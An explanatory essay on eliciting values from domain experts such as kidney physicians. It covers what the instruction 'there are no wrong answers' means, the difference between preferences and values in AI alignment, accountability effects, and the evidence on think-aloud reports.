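# Asking domain experts for reasons rather than right answers when eliciting values

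## What a value-elicitation session asks of an expert

Value elicitation uses structured questions or tasks to find out what a person considers important and how they trade one thing against another. Researchers do it with patients, the general public, and domain experts, such as doctors, lawyers, and teachers, who have professional training and experience in the field the choices concern. The findings go into policies, rubrics for grading AI systems, and the systems themselves. Researchers often tell experts that there are no wrong answers and ask for the reasons behind each choice.

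For example, in a session about kidney allocation, a kidney physician reads two patient profiles and decides who gets the one donated kidney. Patient A is 20, has waited two years, has no dependents and is a perfect tissue match. Patient B is 45, has waited ten years, has four dependents and is a poor match. The physician gives the kidney to B. The interviewer asks what went through her mind, and she talks for a couple of minutes.

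The pair is fictional, but its details come from the British questionnaire used in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (2012), by Clark, Leech and colleagues. Respondents included 113 health professionals and 908 kidney patients, and the questionnaire recorded their choices but not their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues did ask for reasons, but from 20 members of the public rather than experts.

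Such a session produces a choice (B over A) and a spoken record. The choice is later encoded as a preference that a system can use, such as a weight, a rule, a line in a rubric, or a training label. A statistician works from the choices, a researcher reads and codes the transcript, and a developer or policy-maker usually sees only the encoded preference, which may reduce the physician's two minutes of talk to a single number.

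Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, brought together a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor to discuss an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease with sudden flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up and advises the patient to manage at home, take medication or contact a professional. The facilitator told the participants there were no right or wrong answers and asked them to think out loud and explain their decisions. They first ranked factors by placing cards on a gameboard, with wider gaps where one factor mattered much more than the next. They then laid coloured chips on five-point scales to mark which advice was acceptable at each level of each factor. The researchers intend to use these acceptable ranges in a computational model that governs the app's advice.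 The workshop demonstrates a method, but it had only three participants, all from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show what health professionals in general value.

### Facts, standards and values

The physician's choice of B looks like one judgment. It contains at least three, and they differ in whether anyone could mark them.

The physician needs to know how long this graft will last, which is a question of fact. Clark and colleagues told their respondents that 90% of kidneys survive the first 12 months with a perfect match and 86% with an unfavourable one. She also needs to know what the allocation policy requires, which is a question of professional standards. The United Kingdom revised its policy in 2006 to give less priority to tissue matching and more to children, younger adults and people who had waited long. These changes favour both patients, since A is young and B has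 waited, but the physician can look up how the rules settle it. Two questions of value remain: whether four dependents should count at all, and whether eight more years of waiting are worth four percentage points of graft survival.

An answer key is a set of answers fixed in advance as correct and used to score responses. Questions of fact can have one. Nobody can score a forecast of "86%" from a single kidney, but a few hundred transplants can show whether a physician's forecasts are well calibrated. Questions about a standard can also have an answer key, because someone can check the physician's answers against the document. The value question has no answer key. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* notes that no single ethical principle for allocating scarce medical resources is widely accepted, so most allocation systems combine several. Even "first come, first served", which seems fair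 to many people, draws objections from ethicists.

A standard is very often an organisation's answer to a value question. *One and done?*, an article on access to scarce treatments, gives the example of the American Thoracic Society, whose position statement on intensive care affirms that patients should receive all the resources medically appropriate to their needs. Guidelines like this rest on competing moral principles, such as treating everyone equally, favouring some people over others, or maximising total benefit. An examiner can mark a doctor wrong about what the statement requires without showing that the statement is right.

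Experts' answers about values can also depend on their factual beliefs. Clark and colleagues gave respondents the survival rates. Without these, each physician would have used her own estimates, and her choices would have reflected both those estimates and her priorities. Designing the questionnaire also involves value judgments, which can steer the answers. The pilot version listed patients' employment status until respondents objected that this discriminated against retired people and people too ill to work. The researchers also left out a "cannot decide" option, partly because real transplant teams have to decide and partly because many pilot respondents felt uncomfortable choosing and might have used it to avoid doing so.

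### Where the practice comes from

These sessions draw on several older practices with different aims. Decision analysis, which took shape in the 1960s, already separated fact from value. The analyst asks a decision-maker how likely each outcome is, and separately how much it is worth to them.

An expert system is a program that applies stored rules to reach the conclusion a specialist would reach. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes how engineers in the 1980s and 1990s obtained those rules. They ran structured interviews, asked specialists to think aloud while working on a task, and went back over high-pressure decisions with the people who had made them. The engineers wanted knowledge they could write as IF-THEN rules, and for a rule about diagnosis there is usually a right answer.

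Health valuation researchers wanted to learn people's priorities, meaning what they would give up for what. One of their main tools is the discrete choice experiment, such as the kidney questionnaire, in which respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that differ in a few listed attributes. The researchers use the pattern of choices to estimate how much weight each attribute carries.

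Developers of AI systems now ask experts for both right answers and values, often in the same format. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe current training as relying on proxies: developers reward a system when raters prefer its answer to another, when a grader marks the answer correct, or when the answer meets a rubric written for that task. A doctor who rates one chatbot reply above another may have spotted a wrong dose or a breach of guidelines, or she may simply think that patients deserve blunter news. The training label is the same in each case. Zou and Xu similarly object that ranking A over B doesn't record why A is better. They are promoting a rival method of their own, an interview technique named after them, so their account of other methods is partisan, but they describe the rating format correctly on this point.

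### Values, preferences and reasons

Ziegfeld and colleagues, following research on technology design, define a value broadly as anything a person or group considers important in life. Hegemann and colleagues define values more narrowly, as holding across situations, guiding conduct and having some order of priority. A preference favors one option over another, given the person's goals and values. For example, "people who care for others deserve some protection" expresses a value, and "B over A" is a preference.

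A justification is a consideration that a person offers in support of a choice. An operative reason is the consideration that actually moved the person to choose, whether or not they report it. Suppose the physician justifies her choice by saying that ten years is long enough for anyone to wait. If she was moved by the four dependents instead, they are the operative reason, and the transcript contains the wrong one. The justification and the operative reason probably coincide much of the time, but the choice alone can't show whether they did here.

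Researchers who say they want values mostly collect preferences, partly because preferences are easier to express. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) points out that values are abstract and often held tacitly, so tools that let users steer an AI system tend to use more easily expressed things, such as general preferences. The practice also has a basis in economics, where revealed preference theory holds that an observer can infer what an agent values from what the agent does. That theory fits well with the standard method of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare two responses and a second model learns to predict which one they will pick.

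Hegemann and colleagues cite *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9% based values on principles instead.

Those percentages need careful interpretation. Smart and colleagues began with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. All four starting papers are about training models on human feedback. Papers that cite them are likely to work with preferences, so the 82% figure applies better to one large research tradition than to everyone who thinks about AI and values. Classifying the papers also took judgment. Pairs of annotators agreed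 about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with an average kappa of 0.22. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) They agreed more on preferences versus principles, about 86% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.47. Kappa runs low when one answer dominates, as it does here, so these figures don't discredit the results. Still, it is safer to say that most papers in this tradition leave values undefined than to say that 79% do.

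An example from Hegemann and colleagues shows what the substitution loses. A lecturer's digital assistant receives a request for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant politely refuses because the lecturer values consistency and has turned down such requests before. Although the assistant had every past choice to go on, the lecturer would have said yes, because in an emergency this severe, care for the student outweighs the rule. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values, and that representing them as utilities on a single scale ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure.

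### How far an expert's authority reaches

Lay participants can have a good view on whether parents should come first, but it is harder for them to notice what the researchers have left out. In the COPD workshop, the prepared cards included pain but not shortness of breath. The three professionals explained that shortness of breath usually matters more in this disease, wrote a card for it, and put it in the group's top three. Ranking the original cards would not have revealed this gap. The same professionals agreed that the app should ignore shortages of healthcare staff, because a shortage should not limit the care a patient gets. Unlike their point about shortness of breath, this is a value, and a health minister with a fixed budget might reasonably reject it without making a medical mistake.

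Experts' values may deserve extra weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow normative standards appropriate to their social roles, rather than anyone's preferences. If that is right, a system that does part of a doctor's work should meet the standards of good doctoring, which doctors know from practice. But people outside a profession also have a say in its role. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, start from the position that ethicists can offer guidance, but legitimate decisions also require knowing what the general public considers fair. Some experts seem to agree. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which kidney specialists put patients' health first and preferred to leave the societal side of allocation to policy-makers.

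Clark and colleagues found that professionals and patients have somewhat different priorities, so it matters whose values a system encodes. They expressed each group's priorities in years of waiting time. Professionals treated each year by which a recipient was younger as equivalent to 0.48 years on the waiting list, while patients treated it as equivalent to 0.16. For the two patients from the start of this section, the professionals' average weights favour the 20-year-old by the equivalent of about three years' waiting, while the patients' average weights favour the 45-year-old by about four. The professionals' margin is small relative to the uncertainty in their weights, so their result could reverse. The difference over age is more certain because the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Clark and colleagues warn that if professionals' preferences prevailed, allocation might not adequately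 reflect what patients want.

Whether patients should defer to the professionals on age depends on why the professionals weigh it so heavily. They may know that younger recipients do better in the long run, which the questionnaire's 12-month survival figures wouldn't show. That could be checked, and patients would have good reason to accept it. Or they may think that young people have a stronger claim to a kidney, and a surgeon has no more authority on that question than a patient on dialysis. The questionnaire didn't ask for reasons, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

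## What it means to say there are no wrong answers

Many researchers, like the facilitator of the COPD workshop, open their sessions by saying that there are no right or wrong answers. The sentence can mean at least four things:

- The researcher has no answer key for the question.
- Nobody is testing the participant.
- No answer is better than any other.
- The researchers will accept whatever the participant says.

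"There are no wrong answers" can mean several things, some of which can be true while others are false, and a participant can't tell from the sentence alone which one the interviewer means. A value-elicitation session requires only that the researcher has no answer key and that the participant isn't being tested. If there were a key, the session would measure how closely the kidney physician's answers match it, and the researchers could read the key instead of interviewing her. If she thinks somebody is grading her competence, she has a reason to pick the patient her colleagues would pick.

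The session can work even if some answers are better than others. The physician who gives the kidney to B presumably thinks B is the better choice, so an interviewer who tells her that no choice is better is disagreeing with her. Researchers also have to decide which answers to analyse and which to build into a system, so they can't accept all of them.

### What interviewers have said, and why

In *Trading people versus trading time* (2005), Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues interviewed members of the public about how they value different states of health. One task was a time trade-off, which finds how many healthy years a person considers as good as a longer life with an illness or disability. The interviewer described one friend who would live 50 years with paraplegia and another who would live fewer years in perfect health, then varied the number of healthy years until the participant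 found it hard to say who was better off. Participants thought aloud throughout. The interviewers told them there was "no right or wrong answer; we just want to hear how you think", and asked them to voice even thoughts that seemed obvious. They also asked follow-up questions, such as a request to say a little more about how someone had come up with an answer. A participant who suspected there was a correct number might have taken such a question as a hint that hers was wrong.

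Those interviews had no answer key, but some answers were still better than others, at least by the participants' own standards. Near the end, the interviewer used each person's time trade-off answer to predict their answer to a different task, showed them the prediction beside the number they had actually given, and asked which better reflected their thoughts. The researchers also excluded 11 of the 75 participants from the analysis, including two whose answers they couldn't interpret and two who protested against the questions. One protester said that the "ultimate answer is that there is no answer", which may be a considered moral view but can't be used to calculate a trade-off.

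Sometimes the reassurance is about how to use a tool rather than about values. In *CandorMD*, Lin, Sabour and colleagues (2026) tried out software that lets doctors practise telling a patient about a medical error. The 12 participants were practising clinicians, risk managers, communication researchers and patient advocates. The researchers assured them that there were no correct or incorrect ways to use the system, because they wanted to see how people naturally used and reacted to it. This assurance can't have extended to the practice conversations, because the software rated those, for example on whether the doctor explained the error clearly and offered a specific apology.

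A study with judges shows that researchers can ask questions that have right answers without testing the people who answer them. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight sitting US state judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release fictional defendants before trial. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation, followed by notes on how it would change if one fact about the defendant were different. In the second round of interviews, the researchers checked whether the judges had understood the notes, and told them "this is not to test or quiz you". But the questions had right answers, such as what the algorithm would recommend if the arrestee had another pending charge. The judges also answered three written questions before the cases, and half of them missed one of these on the first attempt. The researchers attributed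 this to a slightly tricky question and drew no conclusions about anyone's ability. Their assurance was therefore fair, but it would have been false to tell the judges that there were no wrong answers.

### A study that scored the experts anyway

The sentence caused more trouble in Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*. A health technology assessment judges whether a treatment is worth its cost to a health service. This one involved two drugs for advanced prostate cancer, one of which causes an initial testosterone surge that can lead to spinal cord compression. The literature had no figure for how many patients with this complication become paraplegic, so the researchers asked consultant urologists and oncologists to estimate it and to show how unsure they were, for instance by spreading 20 crosses along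 a scale. They invited 27 specialists, interviewed seven, and got complete answers from six.

Before the questions, the facilitator described to each expert the main biases that affect such estimates and encouraged the expert to control them. The researchers called this a debiasing procedure, and gave as an example of what the facilitator said, "there are no right or wrong answers, we want to know your opinion".

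The experts then answered a seed question, one whose answer the investigator knows and the expert probably doesn't. It asked what proportion of patients starting this kind of treatment have clinically significant complications from the testosterone surge. The researchers scored each expert's answer against published evidence, and in one version of their analysis they gave more weight to the experts who came closer. So this question did have wrong answers, though the researchers had just told the experts there were none. The article doesn't mention telling the experts about the scoring. That assurance wasn't quite true of the main question either, since some definite proportion of these patients do become paraplegic, even if nobody had measured it.

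The scoring also gave some experts far more weight than others. When experts recorded their estimates with crosses, two together received more than 90% of the weight, and they gave opposing answers to the main question. When the same experts assigned probabilities to intervals instead, the weights were more even, although one expert received none. None of this changed the conclusion about the drug, which cost far more per year of healthy life than the health service would normally pay.

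What the facilitator said can reasonably be defended. The researchers wanted each expert's own uncertainty, and as Grigore and colleagues point out, only the expert can judge whether a curve on a screen matches what he or she believes. But an expert can faithfully report a false belief, and the researchers asked the seed question to find out who had done so. "We want to know your opinion" was accurate, so the researchers could have kept that half of the statement and replaced the other half with a request that experts show honestly how unsure they were.

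### Two hard cases

Suppose the kidney physician gives the kidney to A, the 20-year-old with the perfect match, and explains that a poorly matched kidney would probably fail within a year. According to the figures Clark and colleagues gave their respondents, 86% of such kidneys survive the first 12 months, so her choice rests on a factual mistake.

The interviewer still has no answer key for the choice between A and B, and still isn't testing her, but her answer is a worse guide to her own values than the one she would give with the right figure. If a developer encoded it as a strong preference for tissue matching, the system would reproduce her mistake as if it were a priority. It is probably best to let her finish, give her the figure, ask whether she would still choose A, and keep both answers. If she switches to B, her first choice depended on the false belief. Correcting her halfway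 through would be quicker, but she might spend the remaining cases trying to get the facts right for the interviewer.

The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes in the algorithm's notes for real changes to the defendant, so Yacoby and colleagues explained what the notes meant. Once the judges understood, they ignored the notes, because they saw it as their role to decide only about the actual defendant. The researchers had designed the notes to be useful and, in the second round, coached the judges on how to use them. They still reported the judges' refusal as a finding and did not try to correct their view of their role.

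A binding guideline makes an expert's answer harder to interpret. Suppose we add to the example a hospital policy that forbids counting dependents, and the physician gives the kidney to B because of his four children. She may not know the rule, in which case the interviewer can tell her about it and ask again. She may know it and mean that she would break it. Or she may intend to follow it at work but be saying what she thinks the rule should be. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, so the interviewer has to ask which one applies.

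A value-elicitation session should find out if an expert objects to a hospital policy. If she thinks the policy is wrong, telling her that no answer is better than any other would miss her point. But a system that advises the hospital can't adopt her preference while the policy binds the hospital. The researchers can record her objection and pass it to whoever writes the policy. They also need to be careful about who reads the transcript, because if her employer will see it, she is being tested even if the interviewer told her otherwise.

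### Does the sentence make people more candid?

Researchers rarely spell out why they use the instruction, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. The question has no answer key.
2. People who feel tested tend to say what they think the tester wants to hear.
3. Telling people that there are no wrong answers makes them feel less tested.
4. So the instruction produces a more candid record.

The claim that there is no key holds only for questions of value. The claims about people's behaviour need evidence.

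Evaluation apprehension is the worry that an observer is judging one's performance. Socially desirable responding is the tendency to describe oneself too favourably. Obst, Brüheim and colleagues (2016), in *Are the results of questionnaires measuring non-cognitive characteristics during the selection procedure*, looked for this tendency in 226 applicants to a German medical school, who were not yet experts. They gave everyone the same questionnaires on empathy, personality and coping with stress. They told one group that the answers would help to settle doubtful applications, and the other that the answers would have no influence.

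The applicants who thought their answers counted came out as more empathic, and their odds of fitting the questionnaire's "healthy" pattern of attitudes to work were about three times as high. Most of the separate traits didn't differ reliably, though, and the differences that did appear were small to medium. A scale designed to catch people who describe themselves too favourably showed almost no difference between the groups (13.4 against 13.1). The applicants who thought their answers counted also came out as more neurotic, which is unexpected if they were trying to impress a selection committee. Obst and colleagues suggest that they were trying not to look too self-confident, because good doctors are supposed to reflect on themselves. That may be right, but a similar explanation could have been given if they had come out as less neurotic.

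Other evidence suggests that people don't change their answers much to please researchers. Mummolo and Peterson told different groups of online respondents to expect opposite results from the same experiment, to see whether their answers would shift to match. Across five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, they found no sign of this. These were members of the public with no reputation at stake and no interviewer in the room, whereas the applicants in Germany wanted a place at medical school. An expert being interviewed about her own field is somewhere in between, because she has little to gain but is talking to someone who knows her name and her job. On balance, the evidence shows that an interviewer's presence increases socially desirable responding, according to *The Randomized Overclaiming Method (ROME)* (Schnapp, 2023). So it's reasonable to expect some of it in these sessions,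 though we don't know how much.

There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of whether the sentence reduces it, in which some participants hear "there are no right or wrong answers" and others don't. One may exist in the large literature on survey methods. The closest experiments tested other reassuring wordings, and all of those described here involved laypeople.

Schnapp asked 88 German speakers, most of them students, which of 60 English words they knew. Twenty of the words, such as "pulsh" and "quirty", don't exist, so anyone who claimed to know them was overclaiming. Half the participants read that the test was very difficult and that nobody can know everything, and were asked to please be honest. They claimed to know 1.50 of the invented words on average, compared with 1.82 in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study was too small to settle much.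 Its confidence interval runs from roughly half as much overclaiming to about 40% more. Participants also overclaimed so little that there wasn't much to reduce. Schnapp reports that earlier studies of forgiving wordings and appeals to honesty found null or mixed results, with a couple of exceptions.

*A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* reports a more encouraging result. In experiments in 12 countries, more people admitted to breaking the rules when the question gave them a face-saving way to answer. In a related Canadian survey, the face-saving version raised admissions of ignoring government instructions, such as to wear a mask, by about 10 percentage points, but raised admissions of taking permitted risks, such as riding the bus, by only about 3. If this carries over to experts, reassurance should help most where the honest answer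 is embarrassing. It might help a surgeon who quietly favours younger patients to say so, but make very little difference to what she says about tissue matching.

Two things weaken the comparison. The pandemic researchers changed the answers that people could choose from, which is a stronger intervention than a sentence at the start of an interview. They also assumed that more admissions meant more honesty. Schnapp criticises this assumption, which is common in the field, because wording that makes something easier to admit may also lead some people to admit things they haven't done. His invented words avoid the problem, since every claim to know one is false. Researchers can't run a similar check on values, because nobody has a list of values that the physician certainly doesn't hold.

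The argument for the instruction is plausible, but its crucial step is untested. Because the instruction takes only five seconds to say, a plausible argument may be enough to justify including it, provided that what it says is true.

### Answering for how one decided

An interviewer who says there are no wrong answers and then asks for reasons removes the pressure to be right but adds pressure to justify one's thinking. Psychologists would call both pressures accountability, which Lerner and Tetlock defined in a 1999 review as the expectation, spoken or unspoken, that one may have to justify oneself to others. The effects of accountability depend partly on what people have to answer for. Outcome accountability means answering for how good the result was, and process accountability means answering for how one reached it. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes that most workplaces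 mix the two. A value-elicitation session is unusual because the interviewer can ask only about the process.

Researchers often credit this distinction to a 1996 paper by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates. It matters here because process accountability is well regarded. If asking people to justify their reasoning makes them think harder, researchers can do without an answer key and still get careful answers. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* sums up the psychological research as showing that people judge better when they expect to explain and justify themselves.

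Later experiments make this look less dependable. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues, much as a doctor might estimate a risk from age, weight and blood pressure. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the task was simple and each cue contributed separately, but not when the task was more complex and the cues mattered in combination. The paper's explanation is that process accountability helps people analyse what each cue contributes, which is less useful when the answer depends on the whole pattern. Another paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports no such benefit.

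Experts' value judgments often look like the complex kind. In the thesis-extension example, the weight of consistency depended on how severe the emergency was. Ten years of waiting might matter more to the physician when the patient has children to look after. So even the favourable results may not apply to the physician. A more basic problem is that these experiments measured accuracy, which doesn't apply to questions of value. At most, they suggest that people who expect to explain themselves will sometimes consider the details more carefully.

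Accountability can also push people towards the reasoning their own group respects. *Do the Right Thing* describes this among managers in advertising agencies, where research departments tend to favour numbers and analysis, and creative departments empathy and personal judgment. Managers who have to justify their responses may lean further towards their own department's style, which the paper calls "policy bolstering". If experts do the same, a physician who has to explain her choice might talk about graft survival because doctors respect that kind of reason, even if the four children were what moved her. Telling her that the interviewer has no answer key wouldn't help much, since the audience she has in mind is other doctors.

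How an expert interprets a request for reasons may also matter. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* criticizes the experimental research for paying too little attention to what people infer about a relationship when the other person holds them accountable. A senior physician could easily hear "justify your choice" as distrust and "tell me how you thought about it" as interest, even though the interviewer wants the same information either way.

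### Objections to saying it

Experts know that some answers in their field are wrong. An oncologist who is told that there are no wrong answers, and is then asked for a complication rate, may conclude that the interviewer doesn't understand the subject. In the prostate cancer study, the one expert who couldn't complete the task had heard the same reassurance as everyone else, but still objected that the topic was too broad for such a specific comment to be accurate. One frustrated expert doesn't prove much, but this one clearly still cared about being right. The interviewer can avoid this problem by limiting the reassurance to questions where it is true, since an expert can believe a statement like "I don't have a correct answer for which patient should get the kidney."

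Saying "there are no wrong answers" can also sound like relativism, the view that no moral position is more correct than another. The researcher doesn't need to believe that. Someone convinced that there is a right answer about whether dependents should count can still admit to having no answer key to check responses against. But if experts hear the sentence as relativism, it could distort the record. An expert who thinks it would be unjust for anyone to count dependents might soften this to "personally, I wouldn't", and the researcher would then record a strong moral claim as a matter of taste.

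It is harder to dismiss the worry that people will be careless if nothing they say can be wrong. The experiments on process accountability give only mixed support to the idea that asking for reasons will keep them careful. On factual questions, there is some evidence for warning people that answers can be wrong. Schnapp describes a 2001 study by Calsyn and colleagues, who asked members of the public which social service agencies they had heard of. Fewer people claimed to know fictitious agencies when the researchers warned them that some on the list were made up. That is a good reason not to tell people there are no wrong answers when asking factual questions, but it doesn't show that this reassurance makes experts careless about values. A specialist who has agreed to spend half an hour on hard cases probably has other reasons to take them seriously.

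### A wording that says what it means

An interviewer could say something like this to the kidney physician:

> I don't have a list of correct choices for these cases, and I'm not assessing you. You may well think one choice is clearly better, and if so, I'd like to hear that. Some of the medical questions do have right answers. If I think a figure is off, I'll tell you after you've chosen and ask whether it changes anything. If a rule settles the case, I'd like to know what it is and whether you agree with it. We'll keep a record of everything you say, but we may not build all of it into the system.

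This takes about half a minute, and most of it would suit lawyers or teachers with small changes. The promise not to assess her has to be true, so the researchers need to decide beforehand who will see the transcript. If the session includes seed questions, the interviewer should introduce them separately and explain that these have known answers and that the researchers will use them to decide how much weight to give each expert's estimates.

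## Thinking aloud and explaining a choice

The facilitator of the COPD workshop asked the three professionals to think aloud and to explain their decisions. Interviewers often make these two requests together, but the requests are for different things. In a think-aloud report, a person says whatever occurs to her while she is deciding. When asked to explain why she decided as she did, she usually gives a justification. The psychologists who developed the modern think-aloud method wanted only the voiced thoughts, because they expected that asking for explanations would change the thinking they were trying to observe.

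### How a thought becomes speech

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, were writing at a time when many psychologists dismissed whatever people said about their own thinking as introspection. They argued that some of it is good evidence, and that a simple model of memory can predict which parts:

1. Whatever a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at once (perhaps four).
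2. She can speak those items more or less directly.
3. New items push out the old ones. Some of the old ones reach long-term memory, and she can report them later if she manages to retrieve them.
4. Anything she never attended to is in neither place. If somebody asks about it, she has to infer an answer.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head will think of 315 (seven 45s) and then 765, and she can say both numbers aloud, but she can't say how she knew that seven fives are 35, because the answer just came to mind.

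Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of verbal report by how much work it takes to report a thought. At Level 1 the thought is already in words, and the person just says it. At Level 2 the thought is in another form, such as a picture, and she must put it into words, which may slow her down but adds nothing new. At Level 3 she must think further to produce the report. She might have to pick out thoughts of one kind, as when a driver reports only the hazards, or work out something she wasn't attending to.

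Requests for reasons belong to Level 3. To say why she gave the kidney to B, the physician has to connect her choice with something that counts in its favour, and she may never have had that connection in mind. According to Ericsson and Simon, people's motives and reasons are often not directly available to them, and sometimes not available at all. So she builds an answer, and if she hasn't quite settled on B, the new considerations she finds can affect her choice.

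However, the model predicts little effect when the request is for something the person would have attended to anyway, an exception that matters a good deal for value elicitation. A physician who silently argues with herself about B's four children can voice that argument at Level 1, even if it includes the word "because". The level depends on how much extra thinking she needs to produce the words, and their grammar is a poor guide to that. Ericsson and Simon observed that think-aloud reports generally contain no reasons unless the instructions ask for them, but much of their evidence came from puzzles and other problem-solving tasks. People choosing between two patients may well argue with themselves more than people solving puzzles.

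One limit on what experts can report, according to the model, is automation. As a task becomes highly practised, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so nobody can report them. A physician who has seen hundreds of allocation decisions may choose between two profiles immediately, with no steps to report. Ericsson and Simon (1998) later reported in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that experts who think aloud do voice planning, evaluation and reasoning, so they haven't automated everything. The same physician might have nothing to say about a routine pair and plenty about an awkward one, which is a reason to give experts hard cases.

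The other limit concerns feelings. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, point out that Ericsson and Simon explicitly "exclude feelings from the thoughts we will consider". This exclusion doesn't matter for mental arithmetic, but pity for the children might largely decide the kidney case.

### What the standard instruction leaves out

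The classic instruction tells participants to concentrate on the task and merely say their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. It doesn't request reasons or complete sentences. Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up exercises because people, especially students, have a deeply ingrained habit of explaining themselves. Doctors probably have it too, since they explain things to patients all day. One exercise is to multiply 24 by 36 while talking. A good report sounds like "carry the 2", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty", which makes sense only to a listener who knows that 24 times 6 is 144 and 24 times 30 is 720.

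Hertzum and Holmegaard also asked participants how many windows a friend's home has. Most people answer by picturing the home, so the question gives them practice at Level 2 verbalization. During the task itself, the experimenter speaks only to remind a silent participant to keep talking.

In the classic think-aloud method, researchers deliberately don't ask for justifications. Those who do ask are either using a different method under the same name or combining two. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, software testers usually prefer a "relaxed" version in which they also ask users about feelings, opinions and reasons, and they tend to consider the extra information more important than any effect on behaviour. Researchers eliciting values could reasonably make the same choice, as those running the COPD workshop did. But readers told only that "participants thought aloud" can't tell which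 method was used, so they don't know whether an expert mentioned fairness unprompted or in answer to a question.

### Does talking change the result?

Reactivity is a change in thinking or choice caused by reporting on it. The early evidence that explaining is reactive comes largely from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ericsson and Simon review a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, who made some participants give a reason for every move on puzzles with two to five disks. Those participants then solved a six-disk puzzle faster and in fewer moves than people who had practised without giving reasons.

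In 1971, Wilder and Harvey repeated the experiment and told one group to state their reasons silently. That group improved as much as the group who spoke, so the improvement seems to have come from looking for a reason rather than from talking. A third team gave the instruction once at the start, didn't enforce it, and found no effect on the practice puzzle. Ericsson and Simon suspect participants stopped following it. If so, an interviewer who asks for reasons at the beginning of a long session shouldn't assume the expert is still giving them by case 15.

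The largest body of evidence is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best. It pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who reported their thinking during a task with people who did the task without reporting. Plain thinking aloud made no detectable difference to performance (a correlation of −0.03), but asking people to describe or explain what they were doing improved it. All kinds of reporting tended to make people slower.

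Hertzum and Holmegaard report that the result for thinking aloud rests on 47 studies with 1,995 participants, and the result for reports that included explanations on 27 studies with 875. They also say that asking for explanations accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. That figure may be too high, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The meta-analysis expressed its result for thinking aloud as a correlation, and if 0.24 was the correlation for explaining, it would account for only about 6% of the variation (0.24 squared).

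Explaining also doesn't always help. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a study in which people fought a simulated forest fire, a task where timing matters. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who said nothing. Those who only thought aloud fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group.

### Results that don't fit

An average effect close to zero can mean that thinking aloud never affects performance, or that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found the second pattern within a single experiment. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices, a common test of reasoning), and choosing between two gambles. Each student did one kind in silence, one while thinking aloud, and the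 other two with a report afterwards, and the researchers rotated which problems went with which condition. For thinking aloud, they gave the proper instruction, which is to voice thoughts without explaining them.

Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the addition by 14. Across all four tasks, the difference from working silently wasn't significant. The addition result fits Ericsson and Simon's theory reasonably well, since holding partial sums in mind while talking is hard, but the other results don't. The gambles were already in words and numbers, so the theory implied that talking wouldn't change accuracy. The visual patterns had to be put into words, so talking should have been more likely to interfere, but they were the only task where it changed neither accuracy nor speed.

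Russo and colleagues suggest that the students took more care with the gambles, doing the tedious multiplication instead of taking a shortcut, because they knew the experimenter would hear their mistakes. They call this explanation speculative.

A later experiment found that thinking aloud impaired performance on a task that seems undemanding. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 psychology undergraduates to interpret line graphs, such as one relating maize yield to plant density and nitrogen. Each graph stayed in view, so the students had little to remember. Those who studied the graphs silently and then said what they meant interpreted more of them correctly than those who thought aloud. A third group thought aloud alone in the room, to test whether the experimenter's presence was causing the difference,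 and a fourth thought aloud and then gave a summary. Both groups also scored lower on average than the silent group.

Ali and Peebles say their results "definitively demonstrate" that talking does harm, which is too strong for a study with only 15 students in each group. The difference between silence and ordinary thinking aloud was clear, but the article's ambiguous wording leaves it unclear whether silence was reliably better than the other two conditions. A defender of the theory could add that the experimenter sometimes suggested which parts of a graph to try, which goes beyond saying "keep talking".

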